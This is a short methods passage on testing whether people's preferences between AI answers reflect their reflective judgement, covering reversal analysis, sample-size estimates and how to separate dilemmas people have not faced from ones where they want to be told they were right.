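The overall rate of agreement between people's preferences and their reflective judgement can be misleading. Suppose participants make 200 decisions and reverse 40 of them after reflection. If they always preferred the answer that agreed with their earlier decision, their preferences would match their reflective judgement in 160 cases, or 80%, but in none of the 40 where they changed their minds. The evaluator should therefore report those 40 cases separately. If participants preferred the answer they later endorsed in 30 of them, their preferences captured something that their earlier decisions missed. If they did so in only 10, their preferences mostly reflected what they already thought.

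This takes a large sample. By Lee's rule, the evaluator needs about 117 independent reversals to have a good chance of detecting a true rate of 65%. If people reverse a fifth of their decisions, she needs about 585 decisions, or 59 people with ten dilemmas each. She needs more once she allows for repeated choices by the same person. Some reversals will be mistakes, so she can ask for the reflective decision twice, a few days apart, and exclude the cases where the two differ.

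The triage experiments give some support to using preference as a proxy for a person's values, since medics preferred an AI that decided much as they had, but they don't show whether the medics would have endorsed the same decisions after reflection. The proxy may work for dilemmas that people haven't yet faced but fail for conflicts in which they want to hear that they were right, so the evaluator should include both kinds and analyse them separately.

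The pairs of answers that make the same recommendation test whether preference can stand for reason alignment. If participants choose the answer containing the reason they gave earlier no more often than chance, it can't, however well preference predicts their decisions.
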